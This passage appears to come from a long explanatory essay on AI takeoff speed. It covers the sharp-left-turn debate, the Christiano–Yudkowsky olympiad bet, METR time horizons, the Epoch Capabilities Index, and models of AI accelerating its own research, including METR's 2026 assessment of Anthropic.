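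AI training has no comparable waste to eliminate. Developers mostly use gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a network to reduce its errors, and they keep the result. They usually train each new model from scratch, but with far more computing power than the last. If every model used ten times as much as the one before, all the earlier models together would have used about a ninth as much as the newest. Reusing all of that work would be useful, but it would provide far less than a 100,000-fold acceleration.

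Pope also rejects the comparison with condoms. Modern people have new brains trained from birth on different experiences, rather than Stone Age brains placed in new surroundings, so their behaviour tells us little about whether one trained system will keep its goals when its circumstances change. He still thinks a fast takeoff is possible, either because AI speeds up AI research or because AI systems learn to gather their own training data. He expects both to be less abrupt than the arrival of culture and easier to experiment with in advance.

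Pope's title, at least, is too strong. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* asks what we would think if human abilities had risen steadily over millions of years and people consciously tried to maximise their genetic fitness. That would surely reassure us about AI, so our actual history must be some evidence for concern. The critic also thinks Pope's two routes to fast takeoff closely resemble culture, because each generation of AI would help to train the next.

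Steven Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training, but thinks Pope explains only part of what culture does. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), Byrnes divides intellectual progress into producing ideas, selecting the good ones and building on them indefinitely. For example, mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics. Byrnes judged that the AI models available to the public when he wrote couldn't yet do this to any significant degree. They could notice a mistake during a conversation, but they didn't permanently correct what they knew. An AI that could do all three in any field would keep creating situations its developers hadn't foreseen, and might react to them in unforeseen ways. Byrnes's best guess is that the change will happen more gradually than in a single training run, perhaps over a couple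 of years.

Pope's point about wasted learning is therefore only partly right. It is convincing about training, where developers do keep the results. But a model that forgets what it worked out in each conversation is much like an animal whose knowledge is lost when it dies. A good way to retain that knowledge could produce a real acceleration, though nobody knows how large. Pope's history may also be too simple, since many young animals learn by watching their parents, and it isn't clear why human culture took off when it did.

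The difference in supervision also still holds. Natural selection had no foresight and couldn't correct for it when humans invented contraception, whereas developers can test, monitor and retrain a system. Soares accepts that this gives developers a better chance than evolution had. How much better depends on whether people can still understand what the system is doing, which will be hardest with systems that discover things on their own.

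### The olympiad bet

Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about this in late 2021. Christiano predicted that the world economy, which currently doubles about every 25 years, would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. He still gave a fast takeoff roughly a one-in-three chance. They struggled to find anything to bet on, because Yudkowsky also expected fairly steady progress until shortly before the end of the world.

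Christiano and Yudkowsky eventually settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for school students. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) sets out the terms. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would earn a gold medal in any year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky had said at least 16%, but for the technical capability existing by the end of 2025. Christiano explained on the prediction market page *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that he preferred the stricter wording.

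Yudkowsky won the bet. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes the July 2025 announcement by OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level under the contestants' rules, with two 4.5-hour sessions and no tools or internet. The prediction market resolved to "yes", and a commenter on Christiano's post reports that Christiano confirmed the result.

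Christiano had worked out in advance how much this result should count. Yudkowsky had given the event twice the probability that Christiano had, so he earned log₂(16/8) = 1 bit of credit. Someone who had trusted the two men equally would now give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano. A commenter who had said 30% did better than both. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have earned log₂(92/84), or about an eighth of a bit. Christiano later added that neither he nor Yudkowsky had thought about the question very carefully, and that it would be reasonable not to update much either way.

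Christiano also said that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. But he didn't think the bet tested their main disagreement. He thought progress was smooth in crowded and economically important fields, whereas few people had invested in AI for proving theorems, so there was no established trend to extrapolate. There had also been a smaller advance before the gold medal, when an AI reached the silver-medal standard in July 2024, a year earlier. Christiano had thought bronze or silver much more likely than gold, and had said in advance that neither would count in Yudkowsky's favour.

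## Measured AI progress from 2019 to 2026

The olympiad result was a single event, so it can't show whether AI usually advances in small steps or large ones. Two longer records are more useful. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates how long a task each language model can complete, starting with GPT-2 from 2019. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score. Neither record contains anything close to a ten-year jump, but both show progress getting faster.

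### Time horizons

Most benchmarks give the percentage of questions a model gets right, which is hard to interpret and stops being informative once models get nearly everything right. METR measures difficulty in human working time instead. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human expert working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the procedure goes roughly like this:

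1. METR collects self-contained tasks that a computer can mark, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
2. It pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task.
3. It runs the AI model six times on each task.
4. It fits a curve to the results and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

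The curve has the form *p* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*), where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the task's length, *h* is the time horizon and *β* controls how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half.

The time horizon measures tasks by how long they take human experts, though people often take it to be how long an AI can work unattended. AI agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. A two-hour horizon means even odds on average across two-hour tasks, not on each one. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people who are new to the project, so an employee who knows the code might be much quicker.

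METR re-estimated many of its figures in January 2026 with a larger set of 228 tasks. The first five rows below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, and the last comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
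| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

GPT-2's time horizon was about two seconds. From 2019 to late 2025, the horizon doubled about every 196 days. It has doubled every 131 days since the start of 2023, and every 89 days since the start of 2024. METR's older task set gave a doubling time of 165 days for the period since 2023, so part of this speed-up comes from the choice of tasks. But forecasters who expected the old rate to continue have guessed too low. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra guessed that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. By early March the record was about 12 hours, and she called her forecast much too conservative.

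No single model accounts for the growth. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) had seen reasonable arguments that much larger training runs might push the horizon to eight hours by August 2025. Several such runs took place, but Greenblatt judged that progress that year was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, without any very large jumps.

AI Impacts counts a jump as a moderate discontinuity if it equals at least ten years of progress at the previous rate. At one doubling every 196 days, ten years contain between 18 and 19 doublings, which multiply the horizon by about 400,000. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of five hours, so its successor would have had to handle tasks that take a person around a thousand working years.

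Human working time is also an uneven scale of difficulty for AIs. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data without assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same difficulty. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models crossed this easy stretch between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which probably makes progress in 2023 and 2024 look faster than it was. But it can't explain the later progress from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, when the time horizon doubled about every 113 days on the harder part of the scale.

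The growth rate seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times, including cases where people tried a task and failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, a possible bias that remains untested.

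### Why measurement is getting harder

METR is running short of tasks long enough to measure the most capable models. It considers any estimate above 16 hours unreliable, a warning it added in May 2026 when it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results. In January, only 31 of its tasks were eight hours or longer, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the times for the rest. When a model succeeds at nearly every task, the length at which it would succeed half the time is longer than most of the tasks, so a few lucky or unlucky runs can change the estimate a lot. The uncertainty interval for Claude Opus 4.6 covers a twelvefold range, or more than three and a half doublings. That is about a year of progress at the recent pace, so a jump of that size could easily go unnoticed.

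In November 2026, METR published an update with longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. The exponential trend has continued on tasks with checkable answers. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays a report that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

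The models did much worse on tasks that require judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff didn't consider any of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers train models heavily on problems where a program can check the answer, and checking is much harder for tasks like choosing a research direction.

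In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found a similar gap at Epoch AI. None of six models, including the two best on Epoch's own index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

OpenAI and Google have published figures on the tasks that AI completes inside their companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared these figures with the time horizons predicted by converting the models' benchmark scores into METR's units. At an 80% success rate, the predictions were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. A similar prediction for the best models in September was 26.7 hours, while OpenAI's internal figure was about 12 minutes. Naam also found that the internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied.

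Some of this gap is expected, since METR has long said that its tasks are cleaner than real work and that agents do worse on messy ones. The comparison also relies on converted scores, because METR had not measured these models directly on the same work. Still, the gap limits what the smooth curves can show. They are good evidence that progress on checkable tasks has come without large jumps, but nobody has a long enough record to tell whether the same is true of work that depends on judgment.

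### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) covers a wider range of abilities by combining many benchmarks into one scale. Raw scores are hard to compare because an old model and a new one may never have been tested on the same benchmark, and 80% on an easy benchmark may indicate less ability than 20% on a hard one. Epoch therefore uses item response theory, a method from the scoring of school exams, to estimate the models' abilities and the benchmarks' difficulty together.

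In the simplest version, the chance that a model of ability *θ* answers a question correctly is 1/(1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))), where *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce all the known results. Results from models that have taken both an easy test and a hard one put both tests on the same scale, so the index can keep rising after models have mastered the older tests. Epoch sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

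Using data up to August 2026, Epoch AI scores GPT-4 at 126.2, OpenAI's o1 at 142.7 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, at 162.5. No later model on the list had beaten Fable 5 by mid-August, so the best score was two points below the trend line but within its expected range. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were at the top of the list.

### A steeper line

In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), Epoch AI tested whether progress had accelerated on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure. The first was a single straight line, and the second used two lines, one for ordinary models and one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The third could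 bend wherever that best fitted the data. The other five steepened continuously, ranging from a line with a slight logarithmic upturn, through quadratic, power-law and exponential curves, to a hyperbola.

A flexible curve nearly always fits past data better than a straight line, even if it is useless for prediction. Epoch therefore fitted each curve only to the earlier models, checked how well it predicted models released over the next six months, then added one more data point and repeated the test.

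Progress had clearly sped up on three of the four measures. Across those three, the pair of separate lines predicted best, with a one-off rise when reasoning models arrived and then a trend two to three times as steep. Several of the continuously steepening curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch couldn't establish a precise growth rate. The choice of curve matters a great deal for forecasts, because two straight lines imply a faster but steady pace while a hyperbola implies explosive growth.

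WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers haven't concentrated on training for those conditions. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so Epoch may have had too little data to detect a change. The three measures that sped up focus heavily on programming and mathematics, and Epoch cautions that progress may not have accelerated in the same way on other kinds of work.

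Progress can speed up without a discontinuity if small advances come more often or each become a little larger. The ECI shows some acceleration and also a jump. When OpenAI released o1, one of the first reasoning models, in December 2024, it scored 8.4 points above Epoch's line for ordinary models, which then stood at about 134.3. Ordinary models had been gaining six points a year, so o1 was about 1.4 years ahead of them. That is about a seventh of the jump AI Impacts requires for a moderate discontinuity.

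The change in slope has since mattered more than the initial jump. Reasoning models have gained 14 points a year, and by June 2026 the best of them was about 19 points above the old trend, or three years ahead of it. At these rates, the lead grows each year by another 1.3 years of progress at the old pace, though no model after o1 needed to be far better than the one before it. Grace had noticed that lasting changes of pace in other technologies often coincided with a jump, and reasoning models look like a small example.

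### Claude Mythos Preview

The best recent candidate for a jump is Claude Mythos Preview, a model very good at hacking that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. Anthropic has its own version of the ECI that includes internal benchmarks. Anthropic's graph of these scores shows Claude Opus 4.6 at about 153 in early February and Mythos Preview at about 161 two months later.

Anthropic's estimate of how much the trend steepened depends heavily on which model the new trend starts with. If it starts with Claude Opus 4.5, the slope rises from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, a ratio of 1.86. If it starts one model later, with Opus 4.6, the slope rises from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.28. With so few models, each one strongly affects the fitted slope. Eight points in 61 days is about 48 points a year, or three times the old slope, which falls between Anthropic's two estimates.

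At the old rate, eight points is about six months of progress. Two months had passed, so Mythos Preview was roughly four months ahead of the old trend. Even if the 4.28 ratio is right, two months of progress at the faster rate equals 8.6 months at the old one, which would put the model about six and a half months ahead. To be ten years ahead, it would have had to gain around 160 points at once. The whole field gained 36 points on Epoch's scale between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5.

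In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considers several explanations for the rise. It might be a fluke, since one model is weak evidence of a trend. Anthropic might have been catching up with its competitors, or it might have used an unusually large amount of computing power. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests a much larger model, and a company can't keep making increases like that every two months. Todd finds these explanations more plausible than the alternatives that the model had learned general skills for long tasks or that AI was already greatly speeding up Anthropic's research.

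Epoch's figures support the idea that Anthropic was catching up with the best models. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 155.0 on the public ECI, about two points below the trend for the best models at the time. Outside estimates put Mythos Preview at about 161 on that scale, though Todd had heard that this was slightly too high. The trend that week was 159.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 just over two weeks later. Mythos Preview was therefore a much smaller jump for the field than for Anthropic. However, Todd suspects that Anthropic's version of the index gives more weight to long programming tasks, the kind most relevant to automating AI research, so the public index may understate the change.

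Later models make a pure fluke less likely. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz 2026) reports that METR examined Anthropic's internal data in the autumn. METR's central estimate was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of this acceleration to AI doing AI research. Mowshowitz writes that one can still argue from the released models alone for a single step at Mythos Preview and no other change of pace. The unreleased models rule that out because they continue along a steeper trend line.

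AI progress may have jumped and then continued at a faster rate. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos Preview, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, also matched the data quite well. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, but dprkay wasn't sure whether this rules out one unusually large training run. Outsiders can't easily settle the matter, because METR writes in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations anyway. The error bars are also wide enough that dprkay took seriously the possibility that the whole pattern is noise.

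### Emergent abilities

An older debate about language models concerned individual skills. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On one set of arithmetic problems, small versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero, and accuracy rose sharply at 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). Many people took this as evidence that dangerous abilities might appear without warning.

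Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the sharp rise often came from the scoring. Over 92% of the emergent abilities they examined on a large collection of benchmarks appeared under two scoring rules, both of which give no credit for an answer that is nearly right. When they scored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many characters were wrong, it improved smoothly as the model got larger. They also produced "emergent" abilities in image-recognition networks by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

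Suppose a task has 30 steps, a model must get every one right, and its errors are independent. If it gets each step right with probability *q*, it completes the task with probability *q*^30.

| Accuracy per step | Success on a 30-step task | Length of task with 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 4% | 7 steps |
| 0.95 | 21% | 14 steps |
| 0.97 | 40% | 23 steps |
| 0.99 | 74% | 69 steps |
| 0.999 | 97% | 693 steps |

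Accuracy per step rises by only nine percentage points between the first row and the fourth, but the model goes from nearly always failing to usually succeeding. In the last column, the horizon grows about tenfold each time the error rate falls tenfold. Time horizons might therefore grow exponentially because a steady percentage reduction in errors gives a steady doubling time.

Real models don't follow this formula closely. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 80% success only on tasks of about an hour. If its errors had been independent and occurred at a constant rate, its 50% horizon would have been about three hours, but METR estimated 12. Models can't do some short tasks at all, and on some long ones they notice and fix their mistakes. Todd mentions a common view that a model good enough at correcting itself to finish tasks of several weeks should soon manage tasks of several months, which would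 make horizons grow faster than exponentially. A commenter disagreed, pointing out that a junior programmer who can deliver a large feature isn't necessarily ready to direct a project that takes years.

The formula still shows how smooth progress can have sudden effects. People get little value from an AI that does 27 of the 30 steps of a job correctly if they have to find the three mistakes themselves, so it might become useful within just a few model releases. The same applies to harmful tasks. If breaking into a well-defended computer network takes 30 actions in a row, a count of successful break-ins would go from almost none to a great many, but tests of the individual actions could have given earlier warning.

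How much warning they would get depends on the pace of progress. Raising the success rate per step from 0.90 to 0.99 lengthens the 50% horizon from about 7 steps to 69, or about 3.4 doublings. That would take about 22 months at METR's long-run rate of one doubling every 196 days, or about a year at one doubling every 3.6 months.

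## AI that speeds up AI research

AI companies use their own models to write code and run experiments, so a better model may help them build the next one sooner. That model should then help even more. I. J. Good thought such a loop would "unquestionably" produce an intelligence explosion once machines could design better machines than people can. If he was right, past trends are a poor guide to how fast AI will improve.

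Grace objects that feedback loops run at very different speeds. Technology already helps people improve technology, so anyone who expects disaster from a loop needs evidence that it is fast. AI Impacts adds that such loops are common and very rarely go fast enough, or far enough, to dominate everything else. For decades, for example, engineers have used computers to design better computers, and computers have improved quickly but at a fairly regular pace. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that most technologies arguably have some feedback of this kind, and that AI has had it for a long time. Both sides can therefore accept that the loop exists while disagreeing about how strong it is.

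### Why growth tends to slow down

Thorstad develops the objection in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). The hypothesis is that self-improving AI will grow at an accelerating rate for a sustained period and become far more intelligent than people. Thorstad thinks the hypothesis needs unusually good evidence, because growth rarely keeps accelerating for long.

It is rare partly because good ideas get harder to find. Thorstad cites work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues on computer chips. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years between the early 1970s and 2014, but by the end it took 18 times as many researchers to keep up that pace. Each researcher's contribution therefore halved about every ten years.

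The 18-fold rise in research effort is weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion than it seems. It is a little over four doublings. Over the same period the number of transistors doubled about 21 times, so each doubling of effort produced about five doublings of density. Suppose chips had designed their own successors, and a chip with twice as many transistors had done twice as much research. Research would then have grown much faster than the difficulty of the next improvement, and progress would have sped up. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) argues more generally that progress can accelerate even while each improvement takes more work, as long as enough extra work gets done.

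Doubling the number of transistors on a chip doesn't double the research it can do. Thorstad also points out that in fields such as chess and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing power has brought only roughly linear gains in performance, and intelligence might behave the same way. But we have no natural unit for intelligence, and whether growth looks linear depends on the unit. For example, every 400-point gain in chess rating is the same size on the rating scale, but each one multiplies a player's odds of beating any given opponent by ten.

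Thorstad also argues that bottlenecks will hold growth back. Suppose thinking and coding take 90% of the time on a research project, and waiting for training runs takes the other 10%. If AI makes the thinking and coding ten times faster, the project goes about five times faster. If AI makes them instantaneous, the project still goes only ten times faster.

### The standard model

Whether the loop overcomes these obstacles depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find compared with how quickly better AI adds research effort. The usual model represents this comparison with a single number, *r*, the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Software of twice the quality gets the same results from half the computing power. In symbols, *S* = *X*^*r*, where *S* is software quality and *X* is cumulative research input.

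Now suppose AI does all the research, on a fixed stock of chips.

1. To double *S*, cumulative research *X* has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*).
2. Each doubling of *S* therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the one before.
3. After each doubling, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so the work gets done twice as fast.
4. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*)/2, or 2^(1/*r* − 1), times as long as the one before.

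| *r* | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Time for ten doublings, if the first takes one month |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 53.5 months |
| 1 | 1 | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3 months |
| 2 | 0.71 | 3.3 months |

If *r* is below 1, progress slows down even though AI is improving itself. If *r* is above 1, the doubling times shrink fast enough to add up to a finite total. With *r* = 1.2 and a first doubling of one month, infinitely many doublings would fit into about nine months. That is impossible, so progress would have to hit some physical or mathematical limit first. When *r* is only just above 1, the speed-up is also less dramatic than this suggests. At *r* = 1.2, a thousandfold improvement takes 6.3 months, instead of ten at a constant pace.

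Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, writing for the research group Forethought in 2025, concluded that *r* is probably above 1, because AI software has been improving faster than the research effort behind it has grown. They thought the first systems able to fully automate AI development might create dramatically better ones within months, without any new chips. In a follow-up, Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated *r* at about 1.2, but thought it could be anywhere from 0.4 to 3.6. They gave a 60% chance that the resulting explosion would produce more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and a 20% chance that it would produce more than ten.

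That range runs from a loop that soon dies out to one that transforms the world within a year. The simple model also leaves out the time needed to train a new AI system, which can be months however capable the researchers are.

### When experiments need chips too

Researchers need computing power both to run the AI that comes up with ideas and to test those ideas. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, uses a rule of thumb from Greenblatt in which research speed is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With compute fixed, doubling AI labour speeds up research by a factor of only 2^0.55, or 1.46. Each software doubling then takes 2^(1/*r* − 0.55) times as long as the last. At *r* = 1.2, it takes 1.22 times as long, so progress slows down, whereas in the simple model it sped up. With fixed compute, progress speeds up only if *r* is more than about 1.8.

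Research speed can still grow without limit under this rule, if AI labour does. It can't if labour and compute are strong complements, like left and right shoes. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which is low for complements and high for inputs that can replace each other. If labour and compute have equal weight and both start at 1, research speed is

[½*L*^*ρ* + ½*E*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*), with *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*,

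where *L* is labour and *E* is compute for experiments. (At *σ* = 1 this turns into the square root of *L* × *E*.) The table shows how much faster research gets when AI adds labour and nobody adds chips.

| Substitution between labour and compute | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (*σ* = 2) | 4.3 | 30 | No limit |
| Moderate (*σ* = 1) | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
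| Hard (*σ* = 0.5) | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

In the bottom row, even an infinite number of AI researchers would work only twice as fast as the original team. At that top speed, each software doubling takes longer than the last, by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), whatever *r* is. Strong enough complementarity therefore stops the loop even when research is very productive.

Nobody knows which row is right. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to find out using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their baseline model suggested that compute and labour can replace each other. A second version, in which experiments must grow with the largest models to remain useful, suggested that they are complements.

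Which of those versions is right depends on whether researchers can test ideas in small experiments. If they can, better software eases the bottleneck, because each experiment then needs fewer chips. It helps much less if ideas have to be tried at full scale, and there is some evidence that they do. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that better algorithms have multiplied efficiency by about 2.5 a year at the scale of the largest models but by only 1.5 a year at small scale. In the extreme case, a better algorithm is useless until somebody has a computer big enough to exploit it. Cunningham and colleagues also offer an explanation that is less worrying for believers in the loop. Developers expected to have more chips every year, so they may have looked for ideas that would work best on bigger machines.

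### How strong is the loop now?

Cunningham and colleagues, a group of nine economists, tried to put numbers on all this in July 2026 and revised the paper in September. They avoid the term "recursive self-improvement" in their technical work, because people use it for everything from any feedback at all to fully autonomous AI development. They ask instead whether acceleration is self-sustaining, meaning that progress would keep speeding up with no additional people or chips. In their model it is if the product of three numbers is more than 1:

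- the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, which they put at about 1, since both were roughly tripling each year;
- the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which nobody has measured properly;
- the number of ECI points gained when efficiency grows by a factor of *e* (about 2.7), which they put at 6.5.

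The middle number therefore has to be more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching models had made its research 15% more productive.

To see how close Anthropic was, they used an April 2026 survey in which its engineers said AI had made them about four times as productive. They compared this with early 2025, when the benefit wasn't clearly above zero and the best Claude model scored 16 points lower. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. The engineers were probably exaggerating, so the true figure may well be lower, though it also seems to be rising.

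This is only limited reassurance, because the threshold depends on how fast algorithms improve. Published estimates range from 1.5 times a year, for one part of the training process at small scale, to ten times a year for the whole process. In the same formula, these give thresholds of about 42% and 7% per point, and 9% would be enough for explosive progress if the lower threshold were right. In METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

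A loop could also start strongly and then slow down. If AI speeds up only some parts of the research, the other parts eventually limit overall progress. Some algorithms also have little room to improve. For example, code that already uses a chip at 50% efficiency can improve by at most a factor of two. In the near term, Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely, in which AI gets rapidly better at improving algorithms and at other tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, while its judgment improves more slowly.

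They also describe loops that have the opposite effect. More capable AI brings in more money, which companies can spend on chips and data, so compute needn't stay fixed for long. But that depends on other people's consent. Local opposition helped cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR published much better evidence in November 2026, in its assessment of Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time at the company between 12 August and 29 October. METR interviewed about 15 employees and looked at internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

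Even so, METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). Anthropic also had the right to redact anything that wasn't public. METR quotes the company's explanation that its heavy redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is plausible, since the best evidence about what speeds up AI research would presumably also help competitors. But the redactions leave outsiders relying on METR's judgment at the most important points.

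The main published result comes from Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. Since October 2025, scores have risen at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval doesn't account for every choice METR could have made in the analysis, and other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. If Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, 1.9 is too high.

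METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though it thinks other factors probably had more influence in late 2025. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses this figure. The same calculation with the all-developer figure gives only 1.3.

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding bears directly on Thorstad's objection, but it is hard to weigh because Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz notes.

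The result surprised people who follow the subject closely. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. In April, Anthropic said it was well short of a sustained doubling due to AI, which it treats as a warning threshold. By November, it was telling prospective investors that it might imminently reach that threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold by mid-July, though METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

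### Cotra's extrapolation

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have made the researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra also works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version.

Cotra notes that capabilities depend on both better algorithms and more training compute. If algorithms account for half of normal progress and compute keeps growing as before, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. If they account for two thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. To allow for uncertainty about METR's figures, she uses a range of two to three times.

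Algorithms in turn depend on both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and experimental compute doesn't grow any faster, labour has to increase by the square of that factor, or between four and nine times. Finding ideas faster also means the remaining ones get harder to find sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes even more labour. Cotra estimates an uplift of about ten times, as if each researcher could do ten days' work in one. She considers this very uncertain, but it is close to the 12-fold uplift that Anthropic staff informally report.

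She then asks what happens if the acceleration compounds, and concludes that the "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence within a year. An example with round numbers shows how such a forecast can be so short. Suppose AI research starts at twice its old pace, and the pace doubles again after each stretch of progress that used to take two years. The first stretch takes one year, the second six months, and the third three months, so the total never reaches two years, however many stretches follow.

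One reason to doubt that things will go this way is that the ten-fold figure depends heavily on the model used to derive it. In July, Kwa estimated researcher uplift from Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as before. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and nothing else got faster, eight times the code means √8, or about 2.8 times, the research output. Using Greenblatt's rule for compute, Kwa turned this into a 1.77-fold speed-up of overall research and development. By the same rule, doubling the overall pace would need a researcher uplift of only about 3.5. Kwa and Cotra aren't measuring quite the same thing, and AI models improved between July and November. Still, a pace close to double seems compatible with researchers being anywhere from about three to ten times as productive.

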